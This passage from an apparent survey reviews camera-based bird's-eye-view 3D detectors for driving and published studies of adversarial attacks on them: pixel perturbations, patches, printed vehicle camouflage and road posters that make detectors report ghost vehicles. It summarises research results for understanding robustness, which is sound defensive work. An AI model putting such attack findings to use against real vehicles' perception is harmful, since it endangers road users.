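Moving objects still don't line up. An oncoming car at 8 m/s moves 4 m, or about eight cells, in half a second. BEVFormer handles this with attention as well. For each cell, it uses the old and new information together to compute offsets and reads features at the shifted positions, so it can find where a moving car was before. The old map already contains information from the one before it, so BEVFormer needs to store only one map. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this kind of fusion can also carry corrupted features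 forward.

On the validation set, adding past frames raised mAP from 37.5% to 41.6% and NDS from 44.8% to 51.7%, and cut the average speed error from 0.80 to 0.39 m/s. Training on two frames gave most of the benefit, reducing the speed error to 0.47 m/s, while a fifth frame gave almost no improvement over the four that Li and colleagues chose.

Past frames also help with hidden objects, because a car now hidden by a lorry may have been visible a second ago. For objects that nuScenes labels as at most 40% visible, BEVFormer's recall was more than six points higher than that of its single-frame version. In one of Li and colleagues' scenes, the single-frame version missed two buses behind boards, but BEVFormer found them.

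*BEVDet4D* (Huang and Huang, 2022) got similar gains more simply, starting from the lift-splat detector BEVDet. It keeps the previous map, aligns it with the current one, and stacks the two so that later layers can compare both sets of features in each cell. It uses no attention, and the small version runs at 15.5 frames a second, against 15.6 for BEVDet.

Huang and Huang added the parts one at a time and measured the effect of each on the validation set:

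| Version | Speed error | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (BEVDet) | 0.91 m/s | 39.2 |
| Previous map stacked without alignment | 1.54 m/s | 37.6 |
| Map shifted by the car's movement | 1.19 m/s | 39.3 |
| Network predicts displacement instead of speed | 0.48 m/s | 44.0 |
| Extra layers, and map also rotated | 0.38 m/s | 46.1 |
| Varied time gaps in training | 0.33 m/s | 48.1 |

Adding a second frame without alignment made the results worse. Huang and Huang attribute this to parked cars seeming to move between the two maps, which forces the network to work out how much of the shift comes from the motion of the car carrying the cameras. Even with alignment, the speed error was worse than with one frame. It improved greatly when the network instead predicted how far an object had moved between the two maps. The network can read that distance directly from the maps, while speed also depends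 on the time between frames, which varies. The best gap between frames was about 1.25 seconds, probably because a longer gap makes the movement easier to measure until the scene changes too much.

The finished small model scored 33.8% mAP and 47.6% NDS, compared with 31.2% and 39.2% for BEVDet. Of the 8.4 points gained in NDS, 5.7 came from the lower speed error. A large rise in NDS after adding past frames therefore doesn't mean a detector finds many more objects.

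Alignment mattered much less for BEVFormer, which lost only 0.7 points of NDS without it. A likely reason is that its attention can search for the matching place itself, while BEVDet4D compares cells that alignment has already matched.

### Object queries without a map

Some detectors use the same lookup without building a bird's-eye-view map. *DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a fixed set of object queries, learned vectors that each represent one possible object. BEVFormer's evaluation follows DETR3D in using 900 of them. The number of BEV queries depends on the grid size, and each belongs to a fixed patch of ground, whereas an object query can end up anywhere in the scene.

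DETR3D has six layers. Each layer turns every object query into a single 3D point, the current estimate of an object's centre. It projects the point into all the cameras, reads the image features there, and averages them over the cameras that see the point. The queries then exchange information, which helps prevent two of them from predicting the same car, so DETR3D doesn't need a separate step to delete duplicate boxes. Finally, each query produces a box and a class, which may be "no object".

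In *PETR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) identify two problems with this approach. If the guessed point is wrong, DETR3D reads features from outside the object, and even a good guess brings in only the features at one spot. PETR therefore does not project guessed points into the images. For every image location, it takes 64 points along the line of sight, calculates their 3D positions from the camera parameters, and uses a small network to turn these positions into a vector that it adds to the image feature. The object queries can then draw on the features from all six cameras, using the added line-of-sight information to find the relevant ones.

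With the same image size and type of encoder, PETR scored 37.0% mAP and 44.2% NDS on the validation set, compared with 34.9% and 43.4% for DETR3D. Because the cameras are fixed to the car, PETR can calculate the 3D positions once and store them.

Detectors of this type can also use past frames. *ExQuery* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that combine the image features of several frames, methods that combine maps, as BEVFormer and BEVDet4D do, and methods that pass object queries from one frame to the next. StreamPETR, in the last group, keeps its most confident queries and corrects them for the car's movement before using them in the next frame. This takes much less memory than storing a whole map.

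### What counts as a BEV model

DETR3D gives its boxes in the same 3D coordinates as BEVFormer but never builds a grid of features, so the two robustness studies classify it differently. Zhu and colleagues reserve the term BEV for models with an explicit BEV feature map. Xie and colleagues divide camera-based detectors into monocular and BEV-based ones, which puts both DETR3D and PETR in the BEV group.

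The choice of definition affects the comparisons in both studies. Zhu and colleagues compare models in small groups with similar designs, and DETR3D is the only counterpart to BEVFormer without a map, so the broader definition would remove that comparison. The narrower definition would leave BEVFormer as the only depth-free BEV model in Xie and colleagues' study. DETR3D was also one of the more robust models in their tests, so moving it would change its group's average.

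Zhu and colleagues found BEV models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, while Xie and colleagues found them more robust to attacks on localisation. How each study defines a BEV model can explain only part of this difference, because Xie and colleagues' finding rests largely on comparing BEVDet and BEVDepth with two monocular detectors, and both studies count BEVDet and BEVDepth as BEV models.

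The term BEV is still used loosely. *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* (2026) has BEV in its title, but its detector drops the dense grid and samples image features for a limited set of possible objects. More recent work often avoids this confusion by separating dense detectors, which build a map, from sparse ones, which use object queries. The narrower definition, which covers only models that build a map, is more useful for studying whether the map itself adds a weakness.

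### What each direction assumes and costs

Li and colleagues compared the two directions by replacing the map-building part of the single-frame BEVFormer and leaving the image encoder and detection head unchanged. In the table, "operations" means billions of calculations per set of six images.

| How the map is built | mAP | NDS | Position error | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-splat | 34.8 | 39.7 | 0.78 m | 1,088 |
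| Lookup in all image features | 32.5 | 40.4 | 0.84 m | 1,245 |
| Lookup at the projected points only | 35.1 | 42.3 | 0.75 m | 1,264 |
| Lookup around the projected points | 37.5 | 44.8 | 0.73 m | 1,304 |

The lookup was more accurate than lift-splat and needed about a fifth more calculations. However, this lift-splat model did not use lidar to train its depth estimates, and BEVDepth later showed that doing so helps significantly. Looking through all the image features took nearly twice as much memory in training, even with a coarser grid of 100 by 100 cells.

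Lift-splat depends on its depth estimate, which lidar can correct during training. BEVFormer doesn't estimate depth, so it avoids errors in that estimate but can't benefit from this correction. According to *RayFusion* (2025), FB-BEV and DualBEV combine both projection directions to get a better map.

Both directions need accurate calibration. If a camera points 2 degrees away from where the software assumes, lift-splat puts a feature from 20 m away about 0.7 m to one side. In BEVFormer, the same error shifts every lookup by about 40 pixels. A nearby car is much wider than that in the image, but a 1.8 m wide car at 50 m spans only about 41 pixels, so the lookup would miss most of it.

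Li and colleagues tested BEVFormer with random errors in the recorded camera positions and orientations. At the highest level, typical errors were about 2 degrees around each axis and 4.5 cm in each direction. The standard single-frame version lost 15.2% of its NDS, and the version that used image features only at the projected points lost 17.3%. Adding past frames reduced the loss slightly, to 14.3%, and training with small calibration errors reduced it to 8.9%. The version that used all the image features lost only 4.0%, because it uses the calibration only to choose which cameras to use. At the highest error level, it scored 38.8%, compared with 38.0% for the standard single-frame version.

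The image encoder is the slowest part of BEVFormer. On the graphics processor that Li and colleagues used, it took 391 milliseconds, while building the map by lookup took 130 and the detection head took 19. Using one lookup layer instead of six cut the map-building time to 25 milliseconds and lowered NDS by only 1.6 points.

Computation becomes a bigger problem at long range, whether a method projects image features into the grid or looks them up from it. A grid that reaches 150 m with BEVFormer's cell size would need about 343,000 cells, more than eight times as many as the default, and most would cover empty ground. Object queries avoid this growth because their number doesn't depend on the area. *SimPB++* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors at ranges up to 150 m on the driving dataset Argoverse 2. With the same image encoder, the dense detectors BEVStereo and SOLOFusion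 scored 14.6% and 14.9% mAP, while the sparse detectors StreamPETR and SimPB++ scored 20.3% and 28.6%.

### The leading designs in 2025 and 2026

Sparse detectors lead on nuScenes as well, by a smaller margin. Tang and colleagues give validation scores for models with a ResNet-101 encoder and images of 512 by 1,408 pixels:

| Detector | Type | mAP | NDS | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLOFusion | dense | 48.3 | 58.2 | 0.50 m |
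| BEVNeXt | dense | 50.0 | 59.7 | 0.49 m |
| StreamPETR | sparse | 50.4 | 59.2 | 0.57 m |
| GeoBEV | dense | 52.6 | 61.5 | 0.46 m |
| Sparse4Dv3 | sparse | 53.7 | 62.3 | 0.51 m |
| SimPB++ | sparse | 54.9 | 63.9 | 0.49 m |

SimPB++ detects objects in the 2D images and in 3D together, and exchanges information between the two. It also takes enlarged crops of the front and rear images, which help with distant objects. GeoBEV has the lowest position error in the table, though it detects fewer objects than the best sparse models. The low error fits with its explicit depth estimates, which it learns from labelled distances. The sparse detector RoPETR, which has a much larger encoder, still has the highest test-set scores of the camera-only detectors discussed so far.

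The newest design isn't always the most accurate. ExQuery, from November 2026, scored 45.9% mAP and 56.1% NDS with a ResNet-50 encoder, while SimPB++ scored 50.5% and 60.3% with the same encoder and image size. BEVFormer's successor, BEVFormer v2, scored 55.6% mAP and 63.4% NDS on the test set. That is about the same as the sparse detectors StreamPETR, SparseBEV and Sparse4D v2 in *CAM3DNet*'s comparison, although BEVFormer v2 used a different image encoder.

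Dense maps remain common in end-to-end driving models, which use one trained system to turn sensor data into a planned path. A planner needs to know about the road as well as the objects on it, and a grid can hold both. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) presents one such model, BevAD. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark that rewards behavior such as staying on the road and making progress, BevAD beat the older end-to-end models UniAD and PARA-Drive by 3.2 and 2.6 points. It was trained only on object boxes and driven paths, while the other two were also trained on mapping and occupancy.

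*GraphBEV++* (2026) compares end-to-end models on NAVSIM. WoTE, which plans from BEV features, scored 88.3, and GraphBEV++ raised this to 88.7. But GraphBEV++ combines cameras with lidar, so its result doesn't show what cameras can do alone.

Planning scores are a poor guide to how well a model sees. *BEVCast* (2026) compares planned paths on nuScenes with the paths the human drivers took. Over three seconds, the average error was 0.55 m for BEVCast, which plans from a BEV map, 0.72 m for the earlier model VAD, and 0.58 m for SparseDrive, which doesn't use a dense map. AD-MLP had an error of only 0.29 m, although it uses no cameras, only the car's own motion and the driving command. A planner can therefore score well on nuScenes mostly by continuing what the car was already doing.

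Better perception brings only a limited gain even on NAVSIM, a harder test. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares end-to-end models with planners that receive the true positions of everything in the scene. The two best such planners scored 87.9 and 87.5, and the strongest end-to-end model in the comparison scored 84.0.

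## The argument that the weaknesses of image networks carry over

BEVDet and BEVFormer build their maps in opposite directions, but both begin by running every camera image through a 2D neural network. It is reasonable to suspect that every camera-only detector inherits such networks' weakness to adversarial examples, whatever it does with the features afterwards. The argument rests on four premises:

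1. The first stage of a BEV detector is an ordinary 2D image network.
2. Small deliberate changes to an image can mislead such a network.
3. Lifting passes the disturbed features into the map.
4. The later stages do not remove the disturbance.

If all four are true, someone who alters an image slightly can make the detector miss a real object or report a ghost object. The detector may share only the general weakness of image networks, so that an attacker who has the model can find a harmful change to its input. It may also share their particular failures, so that a pattern made against an image network works on a BEV detector the attacker has never seen. Published tests strongly support a shared general weakness, but the evidence for shared particular failures is mixed.

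### The image network at the front

Descriptions of the detectors largely establish that their first stage is an ordinary image network. Wang and colleagues used a standard ResNet in DETR3D, and starting its training from the weights of the monocular detector FCOS3D raised validation mAP from 30.3% to 34.6%. Li and colleagues also used FCOS3D weights to start the ResNet-101 version of BEVFormer, and used weights from DD3D, another monocular detector, for a version with a different encoder.

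Newer detectors do much the same. In 2025, Käppeler and colleagues tested four encoders, starting each from weights from earlier work on images. Their ViT-L encoder, for example, came from EVA-02, a general image model, with further training on COCO and Objects365, two large collections of photographs with objects outlined in 2D.

Training on 3D boxes changes an encoder's starting weights, however. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much of a weakness survives further training in image classifiers. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and tried attacks made on one classifier against others with the same backbone, in about 20,000 pairings. The attacks worked almost as well as white-box attacks when only the target's last layers had been trained, but much less well when all its weights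 had been retrained. An attack made from the public backbone alone worked well in both cases.

Wang and colleagues trained the whole DETR3D network, so it belongs with the fully retrained classifiers. Arakelyan and colleagues did not test 3D detectors, so their result only makes it plausible that a BEV detector keeps some of the weaknesses of its starting weights.

### How much an attack disturbs the image features

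Zhu and colleagues measured the disturbance inside the encoder for two detectors, DETR3D and BEVFormer, which both use a ResNet-101. They ran the PGD attack on each detector with a budget of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, so no colour value changed by more than about 0.4% of its range. They then compared the encoder's features before and after the attack on 200 samples, using the normalised mean square error. The usual definition is

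error = Σ (f′ − f)² / Σ f²

where f is a feature of the clean image and f′ the same feature after the attack. The average error was 4.75 for DETR3D and 4.80 for BEVFormer. The square root of 4.75 is about 2.2, so on this definition the change was more than twice as large as the features themselves. The gap between the two detectors was about a fifth of the standard deviation across samples.

This is good evidence that an image encoder stays easy to disturb inside a 3D detector. It also suggests that BEVFormer's map does not affect how easily its encoder is disturbed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that any difference in robustness between the two detectors must arise after the encoder.

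The measurement is limited evidence that the weaknesses carry over. Zhu and colleagues used the same white-box method on both detectors but calculated the altered images separately for each, so the similar errors don't show that one attack would work on both. The similar errors are also unsurprising because the two encoders have the same architecture and both detectors' published versions start from FCOS3D weights. An encoder that started from different weights might behave differently.

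The error also measures only the size of a disturbance, and two disturbances of equal size can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which features they change. Here mAP fell to similar levels, 1.8% for DETR3D and 1.6% for BEVFormer, but BEVFormer ended with the lower NDS. Zhu and colleagues did not report the error for random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much of the disturbance came from choosing the changes carefully.

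### From the image features to the map

Lifting has no step that checks whether a feature is genuine. If an attack on lift-splat changes the context vector c by Δc and the probability α_d by Δα_d, the point at distance d, which held α_d · c, changes by

α_d · Δc + Δα_d · c + Δα_d · Δc

The term α_d · Δc is the error from a wrong description, Δα_d · c is the error from placing the description at the wrong depth, and the last term combines the two. Both errors can occur at once because the network computes the description and the depth distribution from the same image features.

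In the earlier example of a patch on the back of a car, the first feature was 2.0 and three cells received 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose an attack raises the feature to 3.0 and doesn't change the probabilities. The cells then receive 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The increases add up to 1.0, the same as the change in the feature, because the probabilities add up to 1. Lift-splat spreads this disturbance along the line of sight but doesn't reduce its total.

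Each BEVFormer layer computes its weights from the cell's query before it reads the image features, so it can't give a feature less weight because it looks wrong. If two cameras see a cell and only one image is disturbed, averaging over the cameras would halve the disturbance, but most cells are in view of only one camera.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, provide an experimental test in CARLA, a driving simulator, using six cameras arranged as in nuScenes and a simulated Audi covered in a printed pattern. They first trained the detectors briefly on 500 simulated samples, because models trained on real images did badly in the simulator. One pattern, designed only to disturb the features that BEVFormer's image encoder computes, lowered the average precision of BEVFormer-base, the full-sized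 version, from 0.618 to 0.392.

The same pattern also affected a lift-splat model that marks vehicles on the map, though that model was not used to make the pattern. The model's intersection over union for vehicles fell from 0.509 to 0.380. A disturbance of the image features can therefore persist through both ways of building a map. Lyu and colleagues' main camouflage, which targets the map's features directly, did more damage to both models.

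### Attacks made on monocular detectors

If BEV detectors share particular failures with image networks, attacks made on monocular detectors should also work on them. Xie and colleagues tested this with patches on a small subset of nuScenes. They made one patch for each of seven detectors, designed to make that detector label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. They pasted each patch digitally onto objects in new scenes and ran all seven detectors on the results.

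A patch does some harm just by covering part of an object. Xie and colleagues therefore tested a random pattern of the same size and measured the loss of mAP relative to that control. The table gives the losses, calculated from their full scores, for patches made on three of the detectors. PGD-Det is a second monocular detector, unrelated to the PGD attack.

| Detector under attack | mAP with random pattern | Loss from FCOS3D patch | Loss from PGD-Det patch | Loss from BEVDet patch |
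|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (monocular) | 23.8 | 70% | 55% | 2% |
| PGD-Det (monocular) | 25.5 | 65% | 65% | 1% |
| PETR | 25.2 | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| BEVDet | 19.2 | 47% | 38% | 9% |
| BEVDepth | 23.8 | 41% | 53% | 4% |
| DETR3D | 30.1 | 25% | 18% | 7% |
| BEVFormer | 28.2 | 22% | 16% | 2% |

The patches from the monocular detectors worked on every multi-camera detector, but to very different degrees. PETR lost slightly more of its mAP to the FCOS3D patch than FCOS3D did. Knowing a monocular detector can therefore be enough to harm a detector that combines all six cameras.

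Xie and colleagues also write that BEVDet and BEVDepth are less susceptible to such patches, but their full scores only partly support this. The two detectors lost less than PETR to the FCOS3D patch but much more than DETR3D and BEVFormer. Averaged over the patches made on the other six detectors, BEVDet lost 26% and BEVDepth 24%, the largest average losses of the seven detectors. Patches made on BEVDet and BEVDepth did little harm to any detector, including BEVDet and BEVDepth themselves, which lost 9% and 7% to their own patches.

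A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the target is robust, because the patch may have been weak. Low transfer may also reflect a poor match between the source and target models, according to *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of networks that recognise faked images. It found that a shared backbone and shared pretraining were each associated with better transfer.

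Shared starting weights don't explain the pattern in Xie and colleagues' results. The FCOS3D patch harmed DETR3D and BEVFormer least, even though the published versions of both start from FCOS3D weights. Further training may have changed their encoders enough to remove much of the shared weakness, as it did for many of Arakelyan and colleagues' classifiers, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

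Zhu and colleagues found that pixel perturbations transferred better between detectors with similar architectures, and that whether a detector had a BEV map made little difference. They group FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth as convolutional networks, which process an image by combining neighbouring locations. DETR3D and BEVFormer also contain Transformer layers, which use attention. The FCOS3D patch also caused larger losses in BEVDet and BEVDepth than in DETR3D and BEVFormer. PETR is an exception because it also relies on attention but lost the most.

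Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, separated the effect of the encoder from that of the lifting method by testing BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer with both a ResNet-50 and a Swin-Tiny encoder. Their attack adds a poster to the road surface in the image so that the detector reports a vehicle there. An attempt succeeded if the detector placed an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. With no poster, this happened by chance in at most about 1.5% of cases.

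Posters made on BEVDet with the Swin-Tiny encoder succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on BEVDet4D with the same type of encoder, but in only 10.5% on BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50. This supports the idea that weaknesses follow the encoder. Success also depended on the lifting method. The lowest success rate among the four BEVDet and BEVDet4D models was 8.5%, but some pairs with different lifting methods had rates as low as 2.4%, hardly above chance. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the posters may exploit different features because BEVDet estimates depth and BEVFormer doesn't. If so, a shared encoder isn't enough to make an attack transfer, because the attack depends partly on what the detector does with its image features.

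### Camouflage made for 2D detectors

Lyu and colleagues also provide the main evidence against a strong carry-over. They tested each of five published camouflage patterns (FCA, DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA and CNCA), all designed to hide vehicles from 2D detectors, on the simulated Audi. The tests covered 500 samples with different backgrounds, distances and viewing angles.

With normal paint, BEVFormer-base had an average precision of 0.618. With the five patterns it scored between 0.559 and 0.593, a loss of 4% to 10%. Lyu and colleagues' own camouflage, which they made using this detector, lowered the score to 0.191. BEVFormer-base was therefore far from robust, but patterns that exploit the weaknesses of 2D detectors mostly did not exploit the weaknesses of BEVFormer-base.

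This comparison put the older patterns at a disadvantage because Lyu and colleagues used the published textures without optimising them again for the new set-up. They also report no results for 2D detectors, so it isn't clear how well the patterns would have worked on their original targets under these conditions. In the same test, a patch designed for 3D detectors had even less effect, lowering the score only to 0.601. Some of the weak carry-over may therefore come from using an old pattern in a new setting, although Lyu and colleagues attribute the patch's failure to its small size.

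The weaknesses also carried over more strongly in other models. The table shows the effect of CNCA, which did the most damage overall. The first three rows give average precision for detection, and the others give intersection over union for models that mark vehicles on a map.

| Model | Normal paint | CNCA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.567 | 8% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.626 | 13% |
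| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.404 | 21% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.306 | 40% |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.401 | 34% |
| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.360 | 37% |

BEVFormer-base was the least affected of the six, so its small loss understates how far a 2D camouflage can carry over. Before its extra training in the simulator, BEVFormer-base scored 0.309 with normal paint and 0.227 with CNCA, a loss of 27%. The training doubled the normal score and cut the relative loss to 8%. A model that is less adapted to its surroundings may be easier to mislead, which matters for a detector used on unfamiliar roads.

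Lyu and colleagues then printed the CNCA pattern, covered a full-size Audi with it and took 150 samples with a six-camera rig. They defined attack success as the share of detections made with the car in normal paint that the detector lost when the pattern was on. The rate was 30.0% for BEVFormer-base and 42.8% for BEVDet with a ResNet-50. So a camouflage made for 2D detectors had some effect on BEV detectors outside the simulator.

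These rates aren't comparable with the simulator scores. For the real car, Lyu and colleagues required the predicted box to overlap the true one by at least half, so a box in slightly the wrong place could count as a lost detection. They also didn't test a random pattern as a control, so some of the lost detections may be due to the car's unusual appearance.

### Whether the later stages correct the disturbance

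After the encoder, a BEV detector could in principle use other camera views, the geometry of the scene and its memory of earlier frames to identify a disturbed feature. If these corrected most disturbances, the argument's last premise would be false.

Only objects in the narrow overlaps between neighbouring images appear in two camera views. Zhu and colleagues tested these objects with patches fixed to them in 3D, so that both cameras saw the same pattern in correct perspective. The attack was white-box and calculated separately for each frame. The scores below are NDS for these objects at the 5% patch size.

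| Detector | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (monocular) | 32.5 | 22.2 |
| BEVDet | 33.8 | 11.1 |
| BEVDepth | 37.7 | 11.8 |
| DETR3D | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| BEVFormer | 45.0 | 14.8 |

The second view did not protect the multi-camera detectors, which all ended up with lower scores than FCOS3D. Both cameras see the patch, so averaging their features combines two disturbed views. A second view can help when one camera fails. Zhu and colleagues blanked three of the six cameras so that one view of each overlap remained, and BEVFormer still scored 35.5% or 37.0%, depending on which three they blanked.

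A detector that measured shape could reject a flat poster on the road because it has no height, but a camera-only detector does not measure shape. The camera calibration determines where a feature could lie, but not whether it comes from a real vehicle. In Wang, He and colleagues' white-box tests, which altered only the images, flat posters produced a ghost vehicle within 2 m in 37% to 63% of attempts, depending on the detector.

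Geometry may protect a box's position more than its class. Xie and colleagues found that BEVDepth had an NDS about 53% higher than PGD-Det's under pixel attacks on localisation, while BEV detectors had no clear advantage under attacks on classification.

BEVFormer's memory helps only if the earlier frames are clean. Xie and colleagues measured how far the features in its map deviated from those in a run on unaltered images. When they attacked every frame, this error was 0.11 in the first frame and between 0.22 and 0.28 in the later frames they measured. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, the error in that frame was 0.16, compared with 0.22 under continuous attack. Clean earlier frames therefore reduced the error somewhat but did not remove it. A pattern on a vehicle stays in view from frame to frame, which is closer to the continuous attack.

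### Which premises are well supported

The evidence is strongest for the front of the detector. BEV detectors start with ordinary image networks, usually pretrained on other image tasks, and tiny changes to the input can severely disturb these networks' features. Lifting clearly passes the disturbance on, given how it works and the results of Lyu and colleagues' test with a pattern aimed at the encoder's features.

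The premise that later stages don't remove the disturbance holds well for white-box attacks, where the attacker can choose changes that survive the whole network. It holds less well for attacks made on another model. PETR lost 73% of its mAP to the patch made on FCOS3D, but BEVFormer lost only 22%, and BEVFormer-base lost at most 10% of its average precision to the five 2D camouflages. BEV detectors therefore inherit the general weakness of image networks, but an attack that fools one image network will not reliably fool a particular BEV detector.

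## Whether the bird's-eye-view map adds a weakness of its own

All camera-based detectors start with an image encoder, so the encoder's weakness can't show whether a BEV map adds one of its own. Testing that requires attacking detectors with and without a map under the same conditions. Two large-scale studies from 2023 did this and seem to disagree. Zhu and colleagues found BEV models more vulnerable, while Xie and colleagues found them more robust to attacks on predicted positions.

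Both studies used models from 2021 and 2022, so neither covers the detectors that now lead on nuScenes. Both relied mainly on white-box attacks. They differ in several other ways:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | five camera-only, two with lidar | 17 versions of camera-only detectors |
| What counts as BEV | only models with an explicit map | all multi-camera detectors, including DETR3D and PETR |
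| Data under attack | full validation set, 6,019 frames | nuScenes-mini, a small subset |
| Pixel budget (0 to 255 scale) | 0.1 to 8 | 5 |
| Attack steps | 1 or 10 | 1 to 50 |
| Aim of the attack | any error in the detector's output | wrong class, or wrong position, heading and speed |

### Attacks on the whole prediction

Zhu and colleagues report that BEVFormer's mAP fell from 37.0% to 6.3% under an attack with a budget of 1. In their main text, they attribute the 6.3% to PGD, which alters the image in repeated small steps, but the full scores in their appendix show that it came from a one-step attack. Ten steps of PGD reduced BEVFormer's mAP to 1.6%.

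A one-step attack can overshoot and do less damage at a larger budget. BEVFormer's mAP under the one-step attack rose from 5.4% to 6.6% as the budget grew from 2 to 8, so the ten-step scores are a better guide to the worst case. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Detector | BEV map | Unaltered images | One step, budget 1 | Ten steps, budget 0.1 | Ten steps, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 29.8 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 9.3 |
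| BEVDet | yes | 29.2 | 6.1 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 33.2 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| DETR3D | no | 34.7 | 10.4 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| BEVFormer | yes | 37.0 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |

Zhu and colleagues compare BEVDet and BEVDepth with FCOS3D, and BEVFormer with DETR3D. In both comparisons, the models that build a bird's-eye-view map did worse. Of the two lidar fusion models, the one that builds a map also lost more.

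The table also shows that DETR3D, although it has no map, fell to 1.8% with ten steps and a budget of 1, below BEVDet and BEVDepth. The clearest divide at that setting is between the monocular FCOS3D and the four multi-camera detectors. The map's effect is easier to see at a budget of 0.1, where all five detectors still worked. BEVFormer lost 58% of its mAP there, and DETR3D lost 44%.

FCOS3D differs from BEVDet and BEVDepth in more than the map, notably in using much larger images. Zhu and colleagues checked the effect of image size by retraining BEVDet and BEVDepth on images with four times as many pixels. Under the ten-step attack with a budget of 1, BEVDet's NDS rose from 6.8% to 10.8% and BEVDepth's from 7.0% to 11.0%, still well below FCOS3D's 19.1%. With patches that stayed on each object throughout a scene, however, the larger images closed most of the gap, with BEVDet reaching 18.9%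 and BEVDepth 20.5%, against 20.6% for FCOS3D.

Training differed too. FCOS3D trained for 12 passes over the data without random changes to the images, while BEVDet and BEVDepth trained for 24 passes with random resizing, rotation and flipping. Zhu and colleagues list these settings but consider the differences within each group insignificant. DETR3D and BEVFormer are the better-matched pair because they have the same encoder and nearly the same training, although BEVFormer also uses past frames.

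Whether BEVFormer or DETR3D scores higher under attack depends on the kind of patch. When Zhu and colleagues calculated a new patch for every object in every frame, covering 2% of the object's outline, BEVFormer scored 9.4% mAP and DETR3D 12.1%. When they made one pattern for each class of object and reused it across the dataset, BEVFormer scored higher, at 30.9% to DETR3D's 26.1%.

Zhu and colleagues credit BEVFormer's past frames for this reversal, but results in their appendix suggest that past frames are only part of the reason. With reused patches covering 5% of the outline, BEVFormer had an NDS of 35.9% with past frames and 32.9% without them. Both scores were higher than the 29.5% for DETR3D, which has no bird's-eye-view map.

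### Surplus features in the empty parts of the map

Zhu and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer usually lost more because of the size of its map. Unlike DETR3D, BEVFormer fills every cell of a grid, and most cells cover empty ground. An attack can corrupt the features in those cells, and the detection head may then predict ghost objects there.

Their evidence is a series of pictures of BEVFormer's map at successive steps of a PGD attack. As the attack goes on, cells without objects become more active and false boxes appear in them. The explanation also fits their measurements of the image features, from which they concluded that the difference arises after the encoder.

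But the pictures show one example from one model. Zhu and colleagues did not count ghost objects over many frames or make the same pictures for DETR3D. DETR3D could also produce many ghost objects, since any of its object queries can become a box. The mAP scores can't show whether it does, because missed objects and ghost objects both lower them.

The explanation also fits poorly with the results for reused patches. BEVFormer without past frames has just as many surplus cells, yet it withstood those patches better than DETR3D did. Surplus features may still matter when an attacker recalculates the attack for each frame and can exploit whatever the map contains at that moment.

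Newer work partly supports the idea that the map adds a weakness. In tests on the original lift-splat, Zhuo and colleagues found that small changes in the map features could cause large drops in the final score, but that under persistent noise these features stayed more stable from frame to frame than the image features. They also tried repairing noise damage at different stages. The IoU for vehicles was 16.4% after repairing the image features, 18.7% after repairing the final output and 31.6% after repairing the map. The map features are therefore sensitive, but in this test they also preserved more usable information about the scene than the image features did. Zhuo and colleagues did not test a detector without a map.

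A direct test of the surplus-feature explanation would keep the encoder, image size, training and detection head the same and change only whether the features pass through a bird's-eye-view map. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues ran this test.

### Attacks on class labels and on positions

Xie and colleagues attacked class labels and positions separately. The table gives their results for pixel perturbations, in percent, averaged over different numbers of attack steps. In these tests, BEVFormer did not use past frames.

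| Detector | Class attack, mAP | Class attack, NDS | Position attack, mAP | Position attack, NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (monocular) | 8.6 | 15.4 | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| PGD-Det (monocular) | 9.5 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| BEVDet | 5.6 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| BEVDepth | 7.3 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 16.9 |
| DETR3D | 8.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| BEVFormer | 6.2 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The two studies largely agree on class attacks. BEVDet and BEVDepth scored below both monocular detectors in Xie and colleagues' tests, and below FCOS3D in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues say only that BEV models showed no clear advantage.

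Their scores also agree with Zhu and colleagues' results on BEVFormer and DETR3D, although their group comparison puts the two models in the same group. BEVFormer scored below DETR3D under both kinds of pixel attack, by a small margin for class attacks and a larger one for position attacks. Neither model used past frames.

Depth-based detectors did worse than monocular ones under attacks on class labels but better under attacks on positions. Under position attacks, BEVDepth's NDS was about 53% higher than PGD-Det's, and its mAP was more than twice as high. With a one-step attack, BEVDet scored 6.0% mAP to FCOS3D's 11.0% when the attack targeted class labels, but 12.5% to 9.4% when it targeted positions. Zhu and colleagues never attacked positions separately, so their results don't contradict this. The studies therefore disagree mainly because their attacks had different targets, and partly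 because they define a BEV model differently.

The 53% figure corresponds to a difference of about six NDS points between two badly damaged detectors. When the attack used position-targeting patches instead of pixel perturbations, BEVDepth scored 17.5% and PGD-Det 16.2%, a relative gap of only 8%.

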